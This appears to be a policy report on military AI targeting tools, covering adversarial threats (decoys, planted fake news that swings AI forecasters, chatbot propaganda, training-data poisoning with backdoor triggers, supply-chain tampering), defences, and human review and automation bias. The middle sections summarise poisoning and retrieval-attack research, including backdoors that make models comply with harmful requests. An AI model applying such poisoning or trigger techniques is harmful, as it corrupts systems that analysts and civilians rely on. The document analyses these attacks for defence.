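Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both underclassification and overclassification. Underclassified information can expose a plan, while overclassified information may never reach an ally who needs it. But he warned that software could also make mistakes faster, and that an enemy could piece together secrets from a larger number of declassified fragments. A tool that judges each document separately would pass all three outputs in the harbour example. To catch them, it would have to compare each new document with those already released, which software could do far more thoroughly than a person.

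Before restricting information, an agency should ask what an enemy would gain from it. Iran already knew where the school was, so the note about Minab would have revealed at most that US analysts had looked at the site. The agency could have protected even that by sending the correction to everyone who planned strikes and keeping the image and its source on a restricted system. Agencies should therefore widely share corrections that identify schools, clinics and homes by default, even when they tightly restrict their target lists, scores and queries.

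## Guarding against manipulated inputs and models

An enemy who can't read an agency's outputs may still be able to change them. Suppose a tank stands at the edge of a wood. A drone photographs it, a vision model labels it, a language model combines the label with news and other reports, and an officer reads the summary. The enemy can hide the tank under a net and put a plywood copy in the next field. They can also publish false reports for the language model to find. Years earlier, they may have planted material in one model's training data (data poisoning) or tampered with the software that runs the model.

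Changing the scene or the news leaves the models untouched, so an inspection of the software would find nothing wrong.

### Decoys and disguises

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Some observers thought the tyres protected the aircraft from drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* gives another explanation, from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. She said many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when it has tyres on its wings.

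Moore gave no failure rate, and the evidence from attacks is mixed. Defense Express, a Ukrainian publication quoted by RBC-Ukraine, pointed out that Ukraine had hit Tu-22M3 bombers at the Olenya air base, where tyres covered every aircraft of that type. It argued that a model can learn to recognise covered aircraft if developers train it on them. But a hit doesn't prove that software recognised the bomber, since a drone can fly to stored coordinates or follow a pilot's commands.

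Russia also painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), thought the likely aim was to lure drones that use simple image-recognition cameras away from real aircraft.

Decoys fool people as well. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan sent old, uncrewed biplanes towards Armenian air defences, which revealed their positions by firing. None of these accounts measures how often automated recognition failed.

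Disguises make a tool miss real aircraft, while decoys make it flag false ones. Suppose a tool finds 18 of the 20 bombers at a base and flags nothing else. If tyres laid on the bombers halve its detection rate, it finds 9, and every flag is still correct. If the base also has 20 painted outlines and the tool flags half of them, it produces 19 flags, of which 10 are paint. Staff who check only the flagged objects would discover the paint but not the 11 bombers the tool missed.

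### Fabricated news and AI forecasts

Forecasting tools that search the news can find false articles as easily as true ones. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured how much a single fake article can affect these tools. Stadie also co-wrote the paper on the AIA Forecaster, one of the systems tested in the study.

Zhang and Stadie assumed an attacker who knew the question but had no access to the forecasting system. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets, and a language model wrote one plausible news article about an invented event for each. They first placed the article directly among the passages that a model read. Of the forecasts that had pointed the other way from the fake article, 82 per cent on share prices and 74 per cent on market questions switched to match it. The figure was 88 per cent on political questions.

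When Zhang and Stadie reran share-price forecasts without a fake article, 17 per cent of the comparable forecasts still changed direction. Putting a genuine new article in the same position changed 17 per cent of decisions on market questions, compared with 52 per cent for the fake. Most of the effect therefore came from the false claim rather than from adding an article.

They then let the systems search for themselves. On questions about share prices, a simple system that made one search found the fake in 17 per cent of runs, while the AIA Forecaster, which had ten agents searching separately, found it in 88 per cent. On political questions, the AIA Forecaster found it in 98 per cent of runs and reversed 63 per cent of the opposing forecasts. Thorough searching makes such a system more accurate, but also more likely to find a fake.

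These were rebuilt versions of the systems, and they searched archives of only a few thousand passages. On the open web, a fake would compete with far more material, so the 88 and 98 per cent figures may be too high for the commercial versions.

In 29 per cent of the runs where Zhang and Stadie had planted the article directly, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor model flagged in its written reasoning that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average forecast only when its confidence was high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. An analyst who read the reasoning as well as the forecast would have seen these warnings.

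An agency that tracked only its tool's accuracy could miss such an attack. Some of the fakes pushed forecasts in a direction that turned out to be right, so average accuracy barely changed even though the forecasts moved as the attacker intended.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found similar effects with 500 past questions and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. One fake per question moved 56 per cent of the eligible forecasts across the 50 per cent line, and five fakes moved 69 to 73 per cent. But the models were small and weak. Even without an attack, the best of those that searched the news had a Brier score of 0.184 (lower is better), while forecasting the overall rate of 15 per cent for every question would have scored 0.127. Zhang and Stadie's result is more worrying because much stronger models also followed the fakes in their study.

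### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

Propagandists are already trying to get their content into language models. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the Pravda network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to fill models' training data than to attract readers. Axios reports in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A legitimate industry also helps companies get their content into chatbots' answers. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, puts that market at about $1 billion in 2025 and warns that states can use the same techniques.

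Estimates of how well this works vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim but called it disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported the false claim, while 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute.

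The largest study also found little effect. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with it, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that rates news sites, appears to contradict this. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of their answers. But GDI chose claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers, and the 70 per cent includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 per cent and Claude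 in 28 per cent.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Across eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from reporting no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

These studies suggest that the amount of reliable coverage matters more than the amount of propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, since almost all the Pravda citations in their test came from questions about obscure details. They call gaps in reliable coverage "data voids" and see them more as a weakness of the information available online than as a success for Russia. That distinction is less comforting for intelligence staff, because an enemy can create a data void by inventing an event that reliable newspapers have no reason to cover.

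Planted stories can distort a forecast more easily when it draws on few sources. A forecast of a national election draws on thousands of articles, but a forecast of whether a particular border post will fall by Friday may depend on three, all from one side. The low rates in Greene and Shapiro's study therefore shouldn't reassure someone forecasting an event with so little coverage. Those rates also measure what chatbots say about a claim, not how much the claim changes a forecast's probability.

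### Poisoned training data

Planted web pages affect a tool only while it can retrieve them, but poisoned training data can affect a model long after the pages are gone.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what were then the largest public poisoning experiments. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In these experiments, the trigger was supposed to make the model produce gibberish.

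The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every model size with 250, although the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or fewer than two in a million.

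Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data. If 0.1 per cent were needed, poisoning the largest model here would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, whereas an attacker could write 250 by hand.

The team also tested fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples. The trigger made fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

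Military language models could have the same weakness, because most start as commercial models trained on the public web, and moving a model to a classified network does not remove a backdoor. The trigger could also reach the model there, because intelligence staff feed such models text written by the enemy, such as captured documents and intercepted messages.

But a model that produces gibberish is easy to notice. A backdoor that made a model omit one brigade from its summaries would be far more useful to an enemy, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to create one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

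The result is weaker evidence about vision models that label tanks, because the experiments used text and strangers can't easily add pictures to a military image collection. The people who label the pictures are a more plausible route, and Souly and colleagues note that an enemy could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data. Faster retraining could open another route. Moore wanted users to be able to label new disguises and retrain a model themselves, because a fix that takes six months is useless if the enemy replaces the tyres with something else the next day. But if a force retrains its models on last week's images, some of those images will show scenes the enemy staged.

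Training data can also slant a model without any trigger or secret plan. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an open model extra training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. On the project's website, Waight and colleagues report that human reviewers compared a commercial model's answers to the same questions in two languages and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75 per cent of cases. Solomon Messing, one of the team, later repeated several of the tests on newer models and found the same pattern, describing it as an "underlying issue" that two years of safety work had not changed.

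Waight and colleagues measured tone, so the effect on forecasts, such as whether a leader will lose power, is unknown. An analyst can check for an effect with little effort by asking the question in both languages and investigating any large difference.

### Tampering in the supply chain

A military AI tool depends on a long chain of suppliers, who provide the model, the software libraries around it, the labelled data and every later update. An enemy who gets into one supplier can reach all its customers. In 2020, investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, had installed the update. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer noticed that some log-ins were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a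 backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program. Someone had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the program's maintainer to insert it.

There is no publicly known case of an enemy tampering with a military AI model. Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk over its contract dispute with the Pentagon, not over any tampering.

The usual protection is a digital signature, which shows that a file is the one its supplier released. It doesn't help if an attacker changed the file before the supplier signed it, as happened at SolarWinds. Experts can inspect ordinary software for malicious code, but the Army had not asked for this on some of the applications in its early NGC2 prototype. A model file is harder to inspect because it consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can find a backdoor by reading them. After each update, a force can run the new and previous versions on the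 same inputs and compare the results. This would expose a general change in behaviour, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from those inputs.

### Two sources with one origin

Many of these attacks work better if one false claim seems to come from several sources. When GDI asked Claude about the village of Volnoye, for example, the answer included a warning that all the reports it had found came from the state outlets Sputnik and TASS, and that both cited the Russian defence ministry. A reader who saw only the outlets' names might have counted them as two separate sources.

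In an invented case, an analyst puts the chance that a village has fallen at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Two news agencies then report its capture. Each agency reports 80 per cent of real captures, and wrongly reports a capture in 20 per cent of cases where the village has not fallen. As in the example of the suspicious ships, each independent report multiplies the odds, here by 80 ÷ 20, or 4. One report raises the probability to 50 per cent, and two raise it to 80 per cent.

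Often the analyst doesn't know whether the second agency checked the story or copied it. If c is the chance that it copied, h is the chance that it would report a real capture by itself, and f is the chance that it would report a false one, the second report multiplies the odds by:

(c + (1 − c) × h) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × f)

| Chance that the second agency copied | The second report multiplies the odds by | Probability that the village has fallen |
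|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

With even a 50 per cent chance of copying, the second report adds 10 percentage points to the probability instead of 30.

The error grows with the number of reports. If ten websites carry the story and the analyst treats them as independent, the odds come to 262,144 to 1 in favour of a capture. If all ten copied one ministry, the probability is still 50 per cent. If the ministry is equally likely to announce a capture whether or not one happened, its statement is not evidence, and the probability should stay at 20 per cent.

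### Defences and what they miss

A second sensor helps if it measures something different from the first. Tyres on a bomber change how it looks from above but may not hide it from radar, and a plywood tank has no warm engine. A force could require matching evidence from two kinds of sensor before it lists an object as a target. But better decoys can also imitate heat and radar reflections. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said that American decoys would need to copy an aircraft's signature and its pattern of activity, because an inflatable fighter alone would fool nobody. A second sensor also can't correct a wrong conclusion about a real object. The transmitters behind the grain mill in the earlier example were real, so additional radio receivers would have detected them too.

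An analyst needs provenance records before counting sources, but a language model can't be relied on to use them. When Lu and Zhang labelled the same fakes as the work of a major news agency, an obscure site or a common outlet, the forecasts moved by about 21 percentage points in each case. A list of approved publishers, enforced outside the model, stopped fakes from unknown sites but not those carrying an approved publisher's name. The provenance record therefore needs something harder to forge than a name, such as a digital signature.

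Blocking known propaganda sites is an even weaker defence. GDI, which compiles lists of such sites, had Claude search with and without 191 of them blocked. Blocking almost eliminated those sites from the search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13 out of 34). The same text may have been available elsewhere. Waight and colleagues found that only 12 per cent of the documents matching Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. Even a perfect record of origin can't show that a genuine ministry statement is true.

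A language model can also filter out articles that look fabricated. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the models flagged 98 per cent of the fakes, but also 46 per cent of the genuine passages, since they had no way to check recent events. The researchers then combined a filter with a system that divides the news archive into parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the middle one. The combination stopped attacks that used up to four fakes, but failed against an attack that used sixteen. It also discarded 39 per cent of the genuine news and changed 29 per cent of the decisions when there was no attack. The method requires control of the archive, so an agency can use it on its own news collection but not with a tool that searches the open web.

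Comparing separate models gives little protection against planted news. Zhang and Stadie tested models from five companies, and all of them usually followed the fake news, so agreement between them would only have made the false forecast look more reliable. It is more useful to keep the same model and change the evidence it is given. If removing one article moves a forecast from 60 to 15 per cent, an analyst knows which article to check. Comparing models makes more sense as a defence against backdoors, because two models with different training data are less likely to share one. But most companies train on much of the same public web, so the same poisoned pages could reach several models.

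Known test cases can show whether a tool still works. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose a vision model normally finds 90 per cent of tanks, and its users secretly add 20 old images of tanks to each day's feed and raise an alarm if the model finds fewer than 15 of them. A model working normally would set off the alarm by chance about once in three months. If a fault cut its detection rate to 60 per cent, the alarm would sound on 87 per cent of days.

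The test images must never reach a target list, so somebody has to keep a separate record of them and remove them before then. Test images also reveal only faults that affect familiar images. A new disguise would go unnoticed until someone had photographed it, and a backdoored model would pass unless a test image contained the trigger. A near guess at the trigger would not help much, since similar phrases seldom set off the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

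In adversarial testing, or red teaming, specialists attack a system to find undiscovered faults. SABER, a DARPA programme, aims to build a red team for battlefield AI. DARPA says that researchers have mostly tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than those of war, and that the risks to systems in use "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said in an interview with DARPA that the least explored question is how an enemy could combine several attacks. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the team will have to consider effects on more than one sensor at a time and will work with different amounts of information about the system. Both conditions make the tests more realistic, since a real enemy, for example, may know a lot about a tool or almost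 nothing.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER yet. The examples in its documents are a ground vehicle and a drone, so the results may apply more to tools that recognise objects than to language models that write reports or forecasts. A red team can try only the attacks it thinks of, and its findings apply only to the version of the tool it attacked.

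## Making human review effective

If an old record or a planted story gets past every earlier check, the officer who approves the target is the last person who can stop the strike. That officer can accept a machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Training that only makes reviewers more suspicious may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

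Two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003 are usually given as examples of automation bias. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the missile's automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe failed, and its operators had an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### Iran Air 655

The best-known example of the opposite error is also from air defence. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode this with their own wrong judgement.

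The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had only a few minutes to decide. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

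So the crew may not have distrusted the computer. They had the right data and misread it because they expected something else. More trust in Aegis would not necessarily have saved the airliner, but a second person reading the altitude independently might have.

### Why a more accurate tool can be harder to check

Suppose a reviewer checks 50 targets a day. If the tool gets 10 per cent of them wrong, the reviewer sees five errors a day on average and has good reason to keep looking. If it gets 0.1 per cent wrong, the reviewer sees an average of one error every 20 days, and nearly every careful check turns out to have been unnecessary.

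People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found a similar effect with automated advice. People made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

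A more accurate tool can be the better choice even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If an older tool is wrong about 10 per cent of targets and reviewers catch 80 per cent of its errors, about 2 per cent of the targets they approve for a strike are wrong. If a newer tool is wrong about 1 per cent and reviewers catch only 30 per cent of its errors, the figure drops to 0.7 per cent. But a force may use the newer tool to strike more targets. If it goes from 200 targets a day to 1,000, the number of errors that reviewers miss rises from four a day to seven. A headquarters that assumed its reviewers were still catching 80 per cent of errors would expect two.

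### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of error in May 2025 among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger, from nine countries, who had attended university.

Participants compared each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they called it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

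The main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

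The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they cover only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The 3.9 per cent is 20 cases out of all 516 trials, but the AI's advice was correct in about half of them. Out of the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, 20 cases is 7.8 per cent. The rest of the difference comes from a statistical adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 8.3 per cent is the better estimate of how often a bad recommendation would sway a reviewer.

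Even that figure leaves out some wrong answers. If a cadet had already misidentified the aircraft in the same way as the AI before seeing its advice, the researchers did not count the error as automation bias, because the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

The rates for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever a participant didn't switch after correct advice, and they acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, the count also appears to include people whose first answer was already right. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of the practice rounds. If they did as well in the main rounds, about 199 of the 258 trials with correct advice needed no change, and only about 30 of the 229 "rejections" left a wrong answer in place.

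By the same rough method, cadets kept a wrong answer despite correct advice about half the time, and civilians about four-fifths of the time. These are guesses, because the main rounds were harder than the practice. But they show that the groups could really differ despite their nearly identical rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a supplier's misleading claim about testing might sway cadets just as easily.

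The results may not apply to a headquarters at war. The participants were students who were not under fire, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. The experiment also didn't test missed alerts, where a person fails to notice a threat because the machine gave no warning.

The comparison with civilians also has problems. The civilians answered in 2022, three years apart from the West Point group, and AI became much more familiar in between. The civilians were also right in only 52 per cent of practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but the study can't show that West Point's training caused it.

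The 702 civilians were a subset of the 9,000 adults in Horowitz and Kahn's original study. In that study, the people who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Many people have since started using chatbots daily, so the pattern may have changed. The percentages also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which are a benefit of the advice.

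### Experiments with serving personnel and trainees

The largest military study found more reluctance to rely on AI than deference to it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a replica of a real targeting tool on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

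The team calls this reluctance algorithm aversion, but approving fewer strikes is an error only if the rejected targets were valid. Likewise, the higher approval that came with extra detail is an improvement only if the additional targets were valid. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. That is encouraging, but raising approval of AI targets to the level for human ones would save civilians only if reviewers also became better at spotting bad targets.

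*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a study in which trainees mostly ignored the AI. The researchers showed videos to 54 trainees at Australia's defence academy and asked them to shoot anyone who showed hostile intent. Some videos had correct labels of the kind a vision model produces, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for labels to matter, so they blurred them and tested 27 more trainees, with the same result.

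The trainees' mistakes make that result less reassuring. One set of videos showed a man with either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When he wore military clothing and the pictures were clear, the researchers estimated that trainees had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if he held the rifle but only 32 per cent if he held the camera. A correct label could have prevented many of the decisions to shoot the man with the camera, but the trainees trusted what they saw and stayed confident even when they were wrong. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of the labels.

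Senior officers also say they are cautious about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at two US war colleges about hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.68 when humans shared control with the AI and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous, and they trusted it less for strikes than for gathering intelligence. But the survey measured only what officers say about AI, and those who say they distrust it may still approve its recommendations at the end of a long shift.

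### How much time a reviewer has

None of these experiments tested someone who had already reviewed hundreds of targets that day. Simple arithmetic shows how much the workload could matter. Suppose 20 people, the size of the targeting team in the XVIII Airborne Corps' exercises, do nothing but review targets, each on a 12-hour shift. Together they have:

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes

A hypothetical team with 240 hours of combined reviewer time for 1,000 targets can spend 14.4 minutes on each. If three people must check every target, each person has 4.8 minutes per target.

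It also overstates the time available, because it leaves out meals, briefings and waiting for images to load. Targets also arrive unevenly. If 500 of them arrive in the first two hours, the team has 2,400 minutes to review them, or 4.8 minutes per target. If three people check each target, each person has 1.6 minutes.

Three short reviews may catch more or fewer errors than one long review, depending on how often the reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors in 14.4 minutes and 50 per cent in 4.8 minutes. If three reviewers spend 4.8 minutes each and make their mistakes independently, together they miss only 12.5 per cent of errors, compared with 20 per cent for one reviewer who spends 14.4 minutes. But if all three read the same file and none has time to look beyond it, they will tend to miss the same errors, and together may miss nearly half.

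A team could also divide its time unevenly, spending five minutes on each of 800 simple targets and 52 minutes on each of the other 200. But it is hard to decide which targets are simple. The school at Minab was on file as a military site beside a naval base, so it might well have gone into the five-minute group. Sorting targets by the tool's own confidence would be worse, because its most confident mistakes would get the least attention.

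### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces errors | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Weak, since many people in experiments still changed their answers to match bad advice | An extra look at each target |
| Independent verification | The best available, from a 2025 review of research on automation bias | The most time per target |
| Showing sources and the age of data | It made military personnel less reluctant to use AI, but its effect on errors is unknown | Seconds, if the system already holds the data |
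| Inserted errors | Indirect, from research on searching for rare objects | About 1 per cent of review time in the example below |
| Caps on volume | Arithmetic only | Some strikes wait or never happen |
| A right to stop | Not tested in these experiments | A delay for every stopped target, including valid ones |

Asking reviewers to judge a target before they see the tool's answer may offer only limited protection, because people change their minds easily. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had civilians decide from memory whether a briefly shown image had carried an enemy or a civilian symbol. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

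Military cadets were also easy to sway on a moral question. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. Because the question had no right answer, the result shows that advisers influenced the cadets but not that they led them into error.

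The West Point cadets also judged first, and bad advice rarely swayed them. One likely reason is that they could check the aircraft against a guide, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had disappeared. Judging first probably works best when the reviewer can go back to the evidence. For example, a reviewer could look at a recent image without its label and write down what the building appears to be. If the reviewer writes "school" and the database lists a "naval building", the reviewer should have to cite specific evidence to change that answer later.

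Independent verification is the best-supported remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. In targeting, verification is also a legal duty. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* cites Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to take precautions to verify that their targets are military. Reviewers who only reread the file that the tool used have not verified its output independently.

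Showing the sources behind a recommendation, with the date of each, takes little work and helps a reviewer decide what to verify. The Israeli experiment suggests that such details can overcome excessive distrust. However, Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Warnings were bypassed at Minab, so it would be safer for the system to disable the approval button when the data exceed the age limit.

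Inserting false targets would give reviewers practice at finding rare mistakes and show how many they catch. A headquarters could add ten to each day's 1,000 targets and have software remove them before they reach a strike list. Reviewing them would take 144 of the team's 14,400 minutes a day. If reviewers caught 240 of the 300 false targets inserted over 30 days, their true detection rate would probably be between about 75 and 84 per cent. The false targets have to resemble real errors, such as a clinic with an old military label. Rejecting an obvious error, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, is little evidence that a reviewer would catch a realistic one.

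A cap on volume follows from the time a proper check takes:

maximum targets = total review minutes ÷ (checks per target × minutes per check)

If each target needs three checks of 20 minutes, the 20 reviewers can handle 240 targets in a shift. The other 760 have to wait unless the headquarters finds more reviewers. Some mobile targets will escape in the meantime, and enemy weapons that a strike would have destroyed may kill the force's own soldiers. Commanders may reasonably decide that some targets need fewer checks, but with a cap they have to choose which ones, rather than letting the checks get shorter for every target without anyone deciding that they should.

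Shereshevsky gives another reason to limit the number of targets AI systems produce. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number. In his illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. He and Yuval Shany argue that this could greatly increase destruction even if every target is lawful. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies determined to strike widely would hold back without AI.

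A right to stop lets one reviewer block a target without permission and without harm to their career. It suits fixed sites, where waiting usually just delays the strike, much better than air defence, where holding fire against a real attack can get the crew killed. If reviewers stop 5 per cent of 1,000 targets a day and each takes one analyst two hours to resolve, the headquarters needs 100 extra hours of work a day, or about eight more analysts on 12-hour shifts. Without those analysts, stopped targets would pile up and reviewers would come under pressure to stop fewer.

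### Does a human really decide?

In March, Admiral Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds (quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). Both can be true if the software speeds up gathering and sorting without reducing the time for judgement, but critics doubt that it does. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, objects to the common presumption that errors in these tools matter less because human oversight will correct them. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, cite Israel's reported use of such tools to argue that they can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

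Shereshevsky replies that legal scholars often assume, without evidence, that approval becomes a rubber stamp. Kahn and colleagues also think that early reports that reviews with Lavender lasted seconds were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

In the experiments, Israeli personnel were more reluctant to act on a machine's information than on a human's, and Australian trainees mostly ignored it. These results count against the idea that people inevitably defer to machines, but they don't show that review works under the pressure of a real campaign. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could tell staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants, in which case even a reviewer with no automation bias would approve bad targets. Under US procedure, a human probably does always decide, but that doesn't establish whether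 the person would have decided differently had the recommendation been wrong.

The approval rate can't settle this. Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20. A careless one who rejects 20 at random will catch, on average, 0.4 of them. Both approve 98 per cent. Other observations would tell them apart:

| What to observe | If people really decide | If approval is a formality |
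|---|---|---|
| Inserted false targets | Reviewers reject them far more often than valid ones | Reviewers approve both at similar rates |
| System logs | Reviewers open recent images and original sources before approving | Most approvals follow a glance at the summary |
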